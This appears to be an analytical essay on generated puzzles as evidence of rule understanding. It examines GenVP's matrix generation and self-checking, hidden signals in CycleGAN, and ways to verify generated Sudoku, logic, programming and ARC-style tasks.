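Carpenter and colleagues tested their theory of how people find such rules by writing two programs that simulate the process. FAIRAVEN performs like the median college student in their sample, and BETTERAVEN like one of the best. BETTERAVEN can find more abstract relations and keep track of more goals at once, which, according to the theory, is why some students do better than others.

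A theory that identifies what makes a puzzle hard should also let a psychologist build new puzzles of a chosen difficulty. Embretson, in *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the cognitive design system approach. As Yang and colleagues describe it, Embretson began with the theory of Carpenter and colleagues and added three visual features, such as whether objects overlap or appear distorted. A statistical model, fitted to people's results on existing puzzles, estimates how much each feature adds to the difficulty. The psychologist then builds new puzzles, predicts how hard people will find them and compares the predictions with people's results. A poor prediction is evidence against the theory or the estimates.

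The evidence for such theories is mixed. Hornke and Habon treated writing a puzzle as the reverse of solving one, and had students write matrix puzzles by choosing from fixed menus. The mental operations behind the menus explained about 40% of the variation in difficulty, so the scheme missed much of what makes a puzzle hard. The wider practice of designing tests around explicit claims about what people know has also spread slowly. According to *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 07* (2026), many recommendations for doing so remain "emergent rather than commonplace".

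In this tradition, a successful item is evidence about the psychologist's theory of the task, not about the person who assembled it. Hornke and Habon's students only had to follow the procedure, so the resulting matrices don't show whether a student understood why it worked.

### The hand-written program

One objection to the whole argument is that hand-written programs already make valid matrices in bulk without having learned anything. Yang and colleagues describe one from Sandia, a US national laboratory, that imitates Raven's standard test. Sandia researchers tested 840 of its puzzles on people, who found them about as hard as the originals. Wang and Su wrote the conditions for a valid matrix in formal logic and had a program search for panels that satisfy them. Such a program meets every premise of the argument, because it doesn't pick from a list of choices, its puzzles can be new,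 and they aren't valid by luck.

The usual reply is that the argument concerns rules that a system learned, not rules that someone built in. We already know that the hand-written program succeeds because a programmer wrote the relation into it. Nobody wrote a line in the trained network that makes the number of objects rise, so its success needs another explanation, and learning is a plausible one. The argument therefore also requires that nobody gave the system a working version of the rule. The puzzles can't establish this, so the tester has to know how the system was built and trained.

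This reply defends the inference to a learned rule, but it supports the claim about understanding less strongly. The hand-written program contains information that functions as the rule, and the program applies it without error. Anyone who denies that the program understands the rule must accept that a system can produce unlimited valid puzzles without understanding. Perhaps learning a rule makes the difference, but that needs a separate argument, since a system that learned the rule could produce the same puzzles as the hand-written program.

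The distinction between learned and built-in rules is also unclear in practice. In *A2RBench* (2026), one language model proposes a rule and writes Python code for it, and another checks that the code matches the rule and that a solver could work out the rule from the examples. The first model had to learn how to turn a rule into code. But the resulting code is an ordinary generator program, so a thousand valid puzzles from it are evidence of only one success by the model.

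Neural networks for matrix puzzles differ in how much about the rules their designers supply. Basioti and colleagues point out that two earlier solvers, PRAE and ALANS, have knowledge of relations such as addition and subtraction built in. Shi and colleagues' solver, RAISE, has a separate trained module for each relation, so its designers chose in advance which relations it would learn. GenVP uses one general module to make panels under every relation, but its training puzzles were labeled with the relation for each attribute, so people had already divided the puzzles into attributes and relations.

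## A complete puzzle from a list of rules: the GenVP experiment

GenVP is a neural network that takes a list of rules and draws a whole matrix puzzle to fit them. Basioti and colleagues presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They say its puzzles demonstrate a "deep understanding of the puzzle rules", and they report that 78% of the puzzles' attributes followed the requested rule. But they used another part of GenVP to count these, so the figure is only as reliable as that part.

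### Networks that draw only the missing panel

Earlier systems could complete a puzzle but not make one. In *Generating Correct Answers for Progressive Matrices Intelligence Tests*, Pekar, Benny and Wolf (2020) built the first network to draw the answer to a matrix puzzle. The network, which later papers call GCA, sees the eight given panels but not the answer choices. Pekar and colleagues already made a similar argument that making something is evidence of understanding, calling the ability to produce new correct answers "the ultimate test for the understanding of the question".

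One part of GCA learns to compress a panel into 64 numbers and redraw the panel from them. Another part uses the eight given panels to predict the 64 numbers for the missing panel, which GCA then draws in the same way. Because a puzzle can have many right answers, GCA also adds random variation, meant to change attributes that no rule governs.

PrAE and ALANS, the later solvers with built-in relations, first identify the objects in the given panels and then work out the last panel. RAISE, the solver by Shi and colleagues, can draw a missing panel anywhere in the grid, or several at once. Shi and colleagues also used it to find a panel that broke the rules. They predicted each panel from the others and looked for the one furthest from its prediction.

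The table gives the share of puzzles for which each system picked the right answer from the choice list, averaged over RAVEN's seven layouts.

| System | What it can draw | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCA | The last panel | 32.7% | 41.7% |
| ALANS | The last panel | 54.3% | 62.8% |
| PrAE | The last panel | 80.0% | 85.7% |
| RAISE | Missing panels in any position | 90.0% | 92.1% |
| GenVP | A whole puzzle, or alternative answers to a given one | 94.7% | 96.1% |

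The first four systems have to start from a partly finished puzzle. GenVP can start with no panels at all.

### From a table of rules to a picture

The request to GenVP is a table with a row for each attribute and a column for each relation. A 1 marks the relation the attribute must follow, and the other entries in the row are 0. In the running example, the row for number has a 1 under "progression", and the rows for shape, size and colour might each have a 1 under "constant". The version for RAVEN has five columns, one for each of the four relations and one for "no rule", so a tester can ask for a progression in number but can't specify that the number must rise by one.

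GenVP turns the table into a puzzle in four steps:

1. A network turns the table into row variables, which are numbers describing how the panels in each row relate to one another.
2. Another network turns the row variables into 54 numbers for each panel. These cover the attributes that rules can govern.
3. GenVP draws ten more numbers per panel at random, for features that no rule governs, such as the angle of a shape.
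4. A drawing network turns each panel's 64 numbers into an image of 64 by 64 pixels.

The networks in the first two steps each produce an average and a spread, and GenVP picks values at random from that range, so the same table can give many different puzzles. The drawing network handles each panel separately, so whatever makes the nine panels fit together must already be in their numbers.

GenVP also has networks, here called the rule reader, that estimate the table of rules from a finished puzzle. They turn each panel into 64 numbers and compute the row variables from the 54 that matter for rules. The rule reader makes 14 separate estimates of the table: one from all nine panels, nine that each leave out one panel, three that each leave out one row, and one from the row variables. It then combines them with either a weighted average or a small extra network.

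To solve an ordinary puzzle, GenVP puts each of the eight candidates into the gap and reads the rules of each completed puzzle. It picks the candidate that makes the most attributes follow one of the four relations. It doesn't draw an answer, so its solving scores measure how well it reads rules and give little evidence of how well it can make puzzles.

### Training with valid and spoiled puzzles

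Basioti and colleagues trained both directions together on finished puzzles labelled with their rules. Most of the training objective is a standard quantity called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Raising it trains the drawing network to reproduce each training panel from its 64 numbers. It also makes the panel numbers predicted from a table of rules resemble those computed from real panels that follow the rules. Another term penalises the rule reader for getting the labels wrong.

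All of this uses only correctly completed puzzles. To teach GenVP what a broken puzzle looks like, Basioti and colleagues added two contrastive terms, which compare one puzzle with another. Both use the same formula:

g(A, B) = ‖R̂(A) − R(B)‖² where the rules differ − ‖R̂(A) − R(B)‖² where the rules match

Here R̂(A) is the table that the rule reader produces for puzzle A, and R(B) is the labelled table for puzzle B. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared differences between entries. Training raises *g*, which moves the reading of A away from B's rules where the two puzzles' rules differ and towards them where the rules match.

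In the global term, A and B are two different valid puzzles from the training data. In the local term, B is a valid puzzle and A is the same puzzle with its last panel replaced by a wrong answer from the choice list. Suppose B is the running example and A has four objects in the last panel instead of five. The label for number in A becomes "no rule", while the labels for shape, size and colour stay at "constant". Raising *g* then pushes the reading of number in A away from "progression" without changing the readings of the other three attributes.

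Without the contrastive terms, GenVP's solving score on RAVEN fell from 94.7% to 50.5%, and the score of a version trained on PGM fell from 79.5% to 47.4%. So a network that had learned to model valid puzzles was still poor at telling them from near misses. GenVP makes puzzles without a choice list, but its training relied on wrong answers taken from such lists, which qualifies the claim that generation avoids them. The comparison covers only solving, so it doesn't show how much the contrastive terms improve the puzzles GenVP makes.

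The rule labels mattered too. A version trained without them solved 70.3% of RAVEN puzzles, and a tester couldn't ask it for a progression because nothing in its training would tie a particular column of the table to that relation.

### How often the puzzles followed the request

To test generation, Basioti and colleagues had GenVP draw puzzles from tables of rules, then used the rule reader to recover a table from each puzzle. They counted the attributes for which the recovered rule matched the requested one. The next table shows the results for RAVEN's seven layouts and, for comparison, the rule reader's accuracy on real RAVEN puzzles and the score when GenVP produced alternative answers to a given puzzle.

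| Layout | Real puzzles | New puzzles | Alternative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object in the centre | 99.5% | 83.4% | 94.3% |
| One object on the left, one on the right | 99.8% | 76.1% | 97.5% |
| One object above another | 99.9% | 80.1% | 97.4% |
| One object inside another | 99.9% | 82.6% | 95.7% |
| Two-by-two grid inside an object | 99.0% | 72.5% | 87.5% |
| Two-by-two grid | 97.4% | 75.9% | 92.9% |
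| Three-by-three grid | 97.0% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Average of the layouts | 98.9% | 78.0% | 93.0% |

(The paper prints an average of 99.8% for real puzzles, which doesn't fit its own figures for the seven layouts.)

The request clearly affects what GenVP draws. If requests were spread evenly over the four relations, a generator that always followed the same relation would match only 25% of the attributes. The 93.0% for alternative answers comes from an easier task, because the given puzzle already contains panels that follow the rules. The 15-point gap is a rough measure of how much harder it is to make a puzzle from the rules alone.

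A puzzle with even one wrong attribute isn't valid, however, so the share of fully correct puzzles must be lower than the share of correct attributes unless all the errors fall in the same puzzles. If errors are independent, the chance that every attribute is right is 0.78 multiplied by itself once for each governed attribute:

| Governed attributes | Chance that the whole puzzle follows the request |
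|---|---|
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 5 | 29% |

Some layouts have more governed attributes. With one object on the left and one on the right, each object can have its own rules for shape, size and colour, which makes six. If each attribute is right 76.1% of the time, only 19% of the puzzles would have all six right.

Errors may not be independent. With four governed attributes, as many as 78% of the puzzles could be fully correct if every faulty puzzle had all four attributes wrong. If no puzzle had more than one error, only 12% would be fully correct. Both extremes are unlikely, but we can't narrow the range using the per-attribute score alone. The missing whole-puzzle figure matters more than the per-attribute score of 78% to someone who wants to use the puzzles or argue from them.

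GenVP did worst on progression, arithmetic and distribute-three when they applied to the number or position of objects in a grid. The running example has a rule of this kind. GenVP did better on number rules in the three-by-three grid than in the two-by-two grid, which Basioti and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of examples. A two-by-two grid holds at most four objects, so only two rows rise by one: (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4). A three-by-three grid holds up to nine objects, which allows seven such rows. If this explanation is right, GenVP needs examples of a relation across many values to apply it well.

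### A network that checks its own puzzles

GenVP's rule reader is also its checker, so there are two ways the two directions might agree when both are wrong.

GenVP's puzzle generator and rule reader could share an error because they use the same panel variables and learned from the same puzzles. If those variables barely distinguish two neighbouring sizes, GenVP might draw a row in which the sizes vary slightly when they should be constant. The rule reader might still classify that row as constant, even though measuring the sizes would show that they differ.

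The other is a private code, a pattern in the pixels that affects the rule reader but a person wouldn't notice. For example, the shapes in a row could all be the same size while a faint texture made the rule reader output a progression in size.

Networks trained to invert each other do sometimes develop private codes. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes two networks trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One turned photographs into maps, and the other did the reverse. Training rewarded them when the second network could reconstruct a photograph from the map the first had made. In one case, the reconstructed photograph had the same pattern of black dots on a white roof as the original, although that part of the intermediate map looked solid grey.

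The dots had survived as a faint, fine-grained signal in the map. When Chu and colleagues added fine random noise to the map, with an amplitude about 1% of the brightness range, the reconstruction changed almost as much as it did with far stronger noise. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. A test of whether the second network could recover the photograph would have given the map a very good score for information that no human map-reader could find.

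Later work found such signals hard to remove. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021) describes a similar problem in a network that edits photographs of faces. The network still hid information in the images when they were flipped, shifted and recoloured during training. Adding noise helped somewhat but produced poor images. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) instead filtered the fine-grained signal out of artificial microscope images of cell nuclei. Networks that used the filtered images became better at outlining real nuclei.

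GenVP is less likely to develop such a code, because its training never rewards recovering the requested rules from a puzzle it has generated. The rule reader learns from real panels, including the wrong answers in the spoiled puzzles, and the drawing network learns to reproduce real panels. A hidden signal about the requested rules would not help with either task. GenVP is also a variational autoencoder, or VAE. Chu and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a VAE's output required visible changes to its input image, whereas invisible changes were enough for CycleGAN. A code that carried the whole request would also have produced a score close to 100%, not 78%.

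These points don't rule out shared errors, which can arise even without a reward for the round trip. Basioti and colleagues defend using the rule reader as a checker because it is highly accurate on real puzzles. That accuracy shows it usually finds a rule that is there. A checker must also detect when a puzzle breaks a rule, and a test on valid puzzles can't measure that. A checker that used only the first two rows could get a perfect score on valid puzzles and miss every mistake in the third.

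Basioti and colleagues tested how well each part of GenVP's rule reader could solve RAVEN puzzles on its own. The part that uses all nine panels solved only 48.7%, compared with 87% for the parts that use the last row and one other row. They suggest that the nine-panel part may rely on the first two rows and ignore a wrong panel in the third.

Parts that leave out one panel of the last row did even worse, at about 16%, which is close to guessing. Suppose the third panel in each row should have as many objects as the first two combined, as in (1, 2, 3), (2, 2, 4), (3, 2, 5), but the last panel has four objects instead of five. With the eighth panel hidden, the last row is (3, ?, 4), which would be valid if the hidden panel had one object, so these parts can't detect the mistake.

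The combined rule reader is much better than its weakest parts. It solves 94.7% of RAVEN puzzles, which requires detecting wrong answers that differ from the right one in a single attribute. This supports using it as a checker better than its accuracy on valid puzzles does. But in the solving test, the other eight panels are always correct, all the panels are cleanly drawn, and the rule reader only has to rank the candidates against one another. A puzzle made by GenVP can have errors in any row, and the rule reader has no correct version to compare it with.

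The rule reader could also underestimate GenVP's performance. GenVP sometimes draws small shapes badly, and a rule reader trained on clean panels might misread a blurred but valid row. The true score could therefore be higher or lower than 78%. Correcting the 78% figure would require the rule reader's error rates on valid and invalid drawings of this quality.

An outside checker would help, although GCA's results show that such a checker can introduce its own errors. Pekar and colleagues tested GCA's panels with three solver networks trained separately from GCA. They replaced the right answer in the choice list with GCA's panel and counted how often each solver picked that panel. As a control, they had GCA's drawing network redraw the right answer, which should leave its content unchanged.

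| Solver | Original right answer | Right answer, redrawn | GCA's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WReN | 76.9% | 62.9% | 58.7% |
| LEN | 79.6% | 66.2% | 60.1% |
| MRNet | 93.3% | 80.6% | 65.4% |

Redrawing alone lowered MRNet's score by almost 13 points, so a low score from an outside solver may partly reflect the quality of the drawing. The redrawn right answers serve as a control that separates poor drawing from wrong answers. GCA's own answers scored only 4 points below this control with WReN, but 15 points below it with MRNet. MRNet is the most accurate of the three solvers on original answers, so its larger gap probably includes mistakes that the weaker solvers did not detect.

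Pekar and colleagues also tested three people with extensive training, who chose the redrawn right answer in 65 of 90 puzzles and GCA's answer in 57 of 90, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a simpler study, 22 people compared GCA's answer with the right one on only the attribute that mattered. They judged 70.1% of GCA's answers correct, against 6.4% of randomly chosen candidates.

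The same approach would work for GenVP. A tester could pass real puzzles through its drawing network, give the redrawn puzzles and the newly made ones to an independent solver, and compare the scores. The tester could also easily check for a private code by adding faint noise to the new puzzles before passing them to the rule reader, since this kind of noise destroyed the signal in CycleGAN's maps.

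### Familiar rules on unfamiliar values

The claim of deep understanding also has to be consistent with GenVP's results on PGM, whose tests include puzzles that differ from the training data in a controlled way. In the extrapolation test, Barrett and colleagues kept the rules the same but restricted sizes and colours to the lower half of their range during training and to the upper half during testing. A person who has learned the rule "the shapes get steadily darker" from pale shapes would normally recognise it in dark ones.

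GenVP solved 85.5% of PGM puzzles when the training and test data were alike, but only 16.2% in the extrapolation test. Random guessing would solve 12.5%. Corrected for guessing, GenVP's scores are about 83% and 4%.

Other solvers also struggle with these tests. *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) reports the scores of seven networks that choose an answer from the list. The table compares them with GenVP.

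| What is new in the test puzzles | GenVP | Seven other solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the puzzles themselves | 85.5% | 87.1–99.1% |
| Pairs of rules that never occurred together | 78.6% | 55.3–97.7% |
| Pairs of governed attributes that never occurred together | 73.2% | 38.4–93.7% |
| Sizes and colours between the familiar ones | 65.6% | 56.0–91.6% |
| Rules on line type | 17.6% | 14.1–30.1% |
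| Sizes and colours beyond the familiar ones | 16.2% | 19.2–39.3% |
| Single rules kept out of training | 15.5% | 20.4–48.8% |
| Rules on the colour of shapes | 12.8% | 12.6–16.9% |

GenVP can often handle familiar rules in new combinations, but it does little better than guessing when a familiar relation applies to unfamiliar values or to an attribute that had no rule in training. On extrapolation, it did worse than all seven networks that only choose answers. One might expect it to do better than them if learning to make whole puzzles gave a network a more general grasp of the rules.

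The comparison is limited because the PGM scores measure GenVP's rule reader, while the 78% measures puzzles made by versions trained on RAVEN. A low solving score shows that the rule reader would be unreliable for checking a progression in dark shades, but GenVP might still be able to draw one.

The failure could also lie in perception. A network that has never seen the darkest shades may not be able to tell them apart, even if it would recognise a progression when given the correct shade values. Basioti and colleagues give a similar explanation for RAVEN, where GenVP's score fell from 94.7% to 45.0% on puzzles with sizes outside the familiar range. They think GenVP couldn't extract the features of the new objects, many of which were very small.

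That explanation fits the extrapolation results better than it fits the 12.8% for rules on the colour of shapes. The training puzzles in that test contained coloured shapes, but their colour never followed a rule. GenVP had probably learned to treat colour as irrelevant, since its design separates the features that matter for rules from the rest.

GenVP did apply a relation to a new attribute in an easier case. Basioti and colleagues removed the constant relation for one attribute from the training puzzles with a single central object, but kept it for the other attributes. GenVP still solved every test puzzle. When they removed several arithmetic and distribute-three rules from the training puzzles with one object inside another, its score fell from 99.9% to 47.5%.

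## How to tell whether a generated puzzle is valid

Any claim that a model made a valid puzzle depends on a checker, the program, model or person that decides whether the puzzle counts. GenVP's rule reader checked only whether each attribute followed the requested rule. A puzzle can pass that check and still have two right answers, or give its answer away. It helps to split validity into levels:

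| Level | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Well formed | The puzzle has all its parts in a readable form | A row with only two panels |
| Obeys the rule | The rule holds everywhere it should | (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4), (3, 4, 6) for "rises by one" |
| Solvable | At least one solution exists | A Sudoku whose clues leave a cell with no possible digit |
| One answer | No second answer is equally defensible | (1, 2, 3), (1, 2, 3), (3, 4, ?) |
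| Rule recoverable | A solver can work out the rule from what the puzzle shows | (1, 2, 3), (1, 2, 3), (1, 2, ?) |
| No shortcut | The solver needs the rule to find the answer | A logic puzzle in which one clue states the answer |

The first two levels are enough if the tester only wants to know whether a model can apply a stated rule. The other levels matter when someone has to solve the puzzle, and they are harder to check because the checker has to consider what else a solver might do.

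### Two answers to one matrix

Suppose the panels in each of the first two rows of a matrix contain 1, 2 and 3 objects, and the third row begins with panels of 3 and 4. The missing panel has five objects if the rule is progression by one, and seven if the rule is addition. Both rules fit everything the solver can see, so both answers are defensible, even if the tester asked for a progression and the model drew one correctly.

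The row (1, 2, 3) is the problem because it fits both progression and arithmetic as defined earlier. The only other rows that fit both are (2, 4, 6), (3, 2, 1) and (6, 4, 2). With one to nine objects in a panel, a row that rises by one can start anywhere from one to seven, so a program that picks the starts at random will make both complete rows (1, 2, 3) in one puzzle out of 49. A model that tends to produce the simplest example it can, as Beger and colleagues observed in language models, will probably do so more often.

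A program can look for this kind of ambiguity in four steps:

1. List the rules that a solver might try.
2. Discard every rule that either complete row breaks.
3. Apply each remaining rule to the third row.
4. Accept the puzzle if they all give the same missing panel.

The running example passes because its second row rules out addition. If the third row of the ambiguous matrix began (1, 2) instead of (3, 4), progression and addition would both give three. The puzzle would then have one answer, although nobody could tell which rule had produced it. The check can still miss an ambiguity, since a solver may think of a rule that the tester left off the list in the first step.

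### A Sudoku with two solutions

In a Sudoku, the solver knows the rules from the start, so uniqueness depends only on the clues. A small version uses a four-by-four grid, in which every row, column and two-by-two block must contain the digits 1 to 4. This one has 12 of its 16 cells filled in:

```
. .   3 4
3 4   1 2

. .   4 3
4 3   2 1
```

The first and third rows are each missing a 1 and a 2, as are the first and second columns. The first row can start with 1, 2 and the third with 2, 1, or the other way round, and both completed grids satisfy every rule. Filling in any one of the four empty cells would determine the other three.

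A generator can ensure that a Sudoku is solvable by filling in a complete grid and then removing digits, but the puzzle may still have a second solution. Yato and Seta (2003) showed in *Complexity and Completeness of Finding Another Solution and Its Application to Puzzles* that finding another solution when one is already known is NP-complete for Sudoku and two other puzzles. Anyone can quickly check a proposed second solution, but no known method can quickly find one, or show that none exists, for every large grid.

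Knowing one solution doesn't remove the difficulty. A second solution may differ from it in four cells, as here, or in almost all of them, so the checker can't look only at similar grids. But the result is about how the work can grow with the size of the grid, and a computer can usually check an ordinary nine-by-nine Sudoku in a fraction of a second.

The usual tool is a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a list of conditions. To test for uniqueness, the checker runs the solver to find a solution, adds the condition that at least one cell must differ from that solution, and runs the solver again. If the solver proves that nothing satisfies the longer list, the puzzle has exactly one solution. For the grid above, the second run would return the other solution.

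In *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, Waugh (2026) used a constraint solver to confirm that each of 62,231 puzzles from a Japanese puzzle community had exactly one solution. The puzzles span 94 kinds, and the typical board has 100 cells, so the worst-case result doesn't prevent checking on a useful scale. Waugh's system also has a rule checker that reports which rule a partly or fully solved board breaks, and where. It tests local rules, such as a ban on adjacent shaded cells, before rules about the whole board, such as a requirement that a loop be connected. Its reports are more useful than a bare "invalid" for finding out what a model gets wrong.

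### Solving every new puzzle

Constraint solvers can also check logic puzzles written in ordinary language, if someone first translates the puzzle into formulas. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PuzzleClone*, turned 86 existing puzzles into templates and produced 83,657 new ones from them. The process has four steps:

1. A person rewrites an existing puzzle as a specification. It lists what may vary, what the solver must find, the conditions and the question. Each condition has a formula for the computer and a sentence template for the reader.
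2. A program fills the specification with the original puzzle's values and computes the answer. If this differs from the known answer, the person has made a mistake in the specification.
3. The program picks new values and conditions at random.
4. A solver finds the answer to the new puzzle, and the sentence templates supply its text.

Xiong and colleagues describe two ways to do the last two steps. In forward generation, the program picks conditions and the solver looks for a solution, which may not exist. In backward generation, the program picks a solution first, writes conditions that fit it, and uses the solver to check that no other solution fits. Xiong and colleagues recommend the backward method because it wastes less effort on unsolvable puzzles. Random conditions are more likely to contradict one another when there are many, so the collection has fewer hard puzzles than easy ones.

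They also warn about conditions that give away the answer. In a puzzle about the order of products, one condition might state the position of the product the question asks about. The solver would still report one correct answer, so whoever writes the specification has to prevent this.

A solver also checks only the formulas, so it can miss errors in the sentences. The paper's example of a new puzzle has such an error. Seven students choose from tacos, sushi, pasta, curry and brownies. In the text, nobody who bought sushi bought pasta, and Mason bought pasta and curry but not tacos or brownies. The question then adds the condition that Mason bought three kinds of food. The third would have to be sushi, which he can't have bought along with pasta, so the puzzle contradicts itself.

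The printed answer follows if everyone who did *not* buy sushi bought pasta. In the published specification, the formula for this type of condition and its sentence template use "bought" and "did not buy" in opposite ways. The team may have introduced the mistake when translating the sentences from Chinese. Comparing the computed answer with the known one would not reveal it, because the solver does not use the text.

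### Comparing a fast program with a slow one

In a programming contest, the puzzle is a task such as "find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in this list", and the solution is a program that must work on every permitted input within a time limit. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, had language models write new problems of this kind. There is no general solver for such problems, so the model has to supply solutions too, and AutoCode checks them against each other:

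1. The system picks an existing problem at random from Codeforces, a contest website, leaving out the hardest ones.
2. The model adds, removes or changes conditions to make a new problem. It writes a fast solution, called the reference solution, and a brute-force one, which tries every possibility and is slow but unlikely to be wrong.
3. The system generates test inputs. These include every possible small input, large random or extreme ones, and inputs designed to make inefficient programs run out of time.
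4. It runs both programs on all the inputs and accepts the problem only if their answers always match. The brute-force program may run out of time on large inputs.

A common fast method for the task above goes through the list once, keeping a running total. If the programmer starts the best sum so far at zero, the program returns 0 for the list (−3, −1, −2). The brute-force program tries every run of numbers and correctly returns −1. Exhaustive testing of small inputs is useful because even one short list can expose a mistake like this.

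The test inputs need checking as well, since a correct program may fail on an input that the problem doesn't allow. AutoCode has the model write 40 sample inputs, 10 legal and 30 just outside the rules. The model also writes three programs to tell legal inputs from illegal ones, and AutoCode keeps the one that sorts the samples best. It uses a similar method to choose the program that compares answers.

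The comparison rejected 27% of the problems and raised the share with a correct reference solution from 86% to 94%. For every 100 problems, it removed about ten of the 14 with wrong solutions, but also about 17 of the 86 with correct ones, perhaps because the brute-force program or the tests were faulty. Some of the remaining wrong solutions may have come from the model misreading its own problem the same way twice. Hodel's paired programs for ARC have the same weakness.

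#### Problems their author could not solve

About 4.2% of the problems could be solved by people or other models, but not by the model that wrote them. In the example Zhou and colleagues give, two restaurant chains open branches at the junctions of a road network. Neighbouring junctions can't have different chains, and junctions two steps apart can't have the same one. Both chains must appear, and the total must be as large as possible.

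For a straight road with five junctions, the model's worked example gives a maximum of three restaurants, but four fit, with one chain at junctions 1 and 2 and the other at 4 and 5. The question is sound even though its intended answer is wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that AutoCode discards valid problems when the reference solution is wrong, so a rejection is weak evidence that the problem itself is faulty.

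#### Whether models can judge quality

Leading competitive programmers also graded the problems, judging 61.6% good enough for training models and 3.2% good enough for the top international student contests. A language model could not have replaced these experts, since the correlation between their ratings and those of OpenAI's o3 was 0.07 for quality and 0.11 for novelty, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

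The experts' quality ratings correlated at 0.71 with one another, so the low figures aren't simply due to the lack of a shared standard. o3's quality ratings correlated at 0.72 with those of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, and someone who had only the two models' ratings might have taken this agreement as a sign of accuracy. Current models may be better judges than these two, which date from 2024 and 2025, but agreement between models wouldn't show that they are.

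A problem's difficulty was a better guide to its quality. It correlated with the experts' quality ratings at up to 0.60, but a model's own estimate of difficulty reached only about 0.18.

### Testing a puzzle against rival rules

Even when two programs agree on every answer in a puzzle, its rule may be impossible to work out. This matters for ARC because the solver sees only examples. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, tested for this problem when they built training data for ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the original ARC. Their collection, released in November 2026, has 12,000 rules and 95,993 tasks. One rule selects a particular object, shifts it up one cell and draws the original over the shifted copy. The collection shows how to check puzzles, but it doesn't show what a language model can invent, because a search program chose the rules from a purpose-built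 programming language.

Each task has five example pairs and one test pair. To be accepted, it must pass four tests:

1. Running the rule on each of the six inputs must give exactly the stored output.
2. Each stage of the rule must make a difference to at least two outputs. If shifting the object never changed anything, a solver couldn't know that the rule includes a shift.
3. Every rival rule must give a wrong output for at least two of the six pairs. The rivals are up to eight rules that behave most like the true one, and all the rules that differ from it in a single component.
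4. None of 12 shortcut solvers may get the test pair right. These use simple tricks such as leaving the input unchanged, swapping two colours, cropping the background or copying the output of an example.

The third test requires the rival rule to give two wrong outputs because a single wrong output could be in the test pair. The five examples would then fit both the true rule and its rival, and the solver couldn't choose between them. With two wrong outputs, at least one example rules out the rival. The same requirement works for matrices if each row counts as a pair. The matrix (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4), (3, 4, 5) passes because addition fails in the second and third rows. The matrix (1, 2, 3), (1, 2, 3), (3, 4, 5) does not pass because addition fails only in the third row, where the solver has to supply the answer.

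The tests rejected many candidates, and the program found an acceptable task for 13,166 of the 18,635 rules it tried (71%). The shortcut solvers were also useful, since they solved 15.7% of the tasks from the same team's earlier generator.

But a shortcut around one rule may be the correct way to apply another. Cropping is a shortcut when the rule involves comparing objects, but it is the right method when the rule is to cut out part of the grid. In the official ARC-AGI-2 training tasks, 23.7% of the outputs that are smaller than their inputs are a piece of the input. In Nguyen and Trinh's collection, only 0.1% are, because the fourth test rejects tasks that cropping solves. A strict checker can thus narrow a collection while making each puzzle more reliable.

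Nguyen and Trinh point out that passing the third test rules out only the rivals they tried, and that they never tested whether people or models could infer the rules. Language models they had trained for ARC solved three to five of 30 tasks from the collection (10% to 17%). With the same limit on thinking, these models solved 30% to 33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 test inputs in single attempts. The new tasks may be harder, or their examples may not give enough information to infer the rules. Testing the tasks on people would help separate these explanations.

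### Asking people

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, had people review every puzzle. Their November 2026 dataset builds on ConceptARC, a set of handmade ARC-style tasks sorted into 16 concepts such as "Inside and Outside" and "Count". Their program makes new tasks by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action to apply to them. It allows only combinations that express the chosen concept. They made 100 tasks for each concept, each with three example pairs and ten test pairs.

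The program rejected unsuitable grids, and the team looked at every task while making the dataset. A research assistant then reviewed all 1,600 tasks, checking whether the rule was consistent across the pairs and whether the three examples were enough to determine it. About 100 tasks (6.2%) that had passed the earlier checks failed this review.

After the team fixed these, a second reviewer accepted 1,596 of the 1,600 tasks (99.75%). Mondorf and colleagues also report that the two reviewers agreed on 98.03% of the tasks the first had accepted. The 98.03% figure can't reflect agreement on validity alone, because the second reviewer rejected only four tasks, which would put agreement above 99.7%. It may include other judgements, such as which concept a task expresses.

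The review also tested whether people could recognise the concepts. An annotator who didn't know the intended concept chose from the 16 labels and "Other", and picked the intended one for 96.75% of the tasks. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The most common error was choosing "Other" for "Complete Shape" tasks, which happened in 8% of them.

This is good evidence that the tasks express their concepts, but a concept is broader than a rule. For example, one "Inside and Outside" task recolours lines inside a container, while another removes coloured cells between two lines. An annotator could therefore name the concept correctly without knowing the exact rule. The first reviewer also saw the ten test pairs with their outputs, which may have made the rule seem more obvious than it would to a solver with only three examples. A stricter review would hide those outputs and have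 the reviewer produce them.

Trying to solve the tasks gives further evidence of whether they are valid, but mainly when the attempt succeeds. For 68.9% of the tasks, the models that Mondorf and colleagues tested could between them solve all ten test inputs, so those tasks are very likely solvable. The rest may be faulty or just difficult. The best single model solved all ten inputs on only 23.2% of the tasks.

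### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

A checker that sometimes errs can still give a good estimate of how many puzzles are valid, if the tester knows how often it makes each kind of mistake. Let *s* be the share of valid puzzles that it accepts and *f* the share of invalid puzzles that it accepts. The accepted puzzles are a mixture of the two:

measured rate = *s* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

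Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

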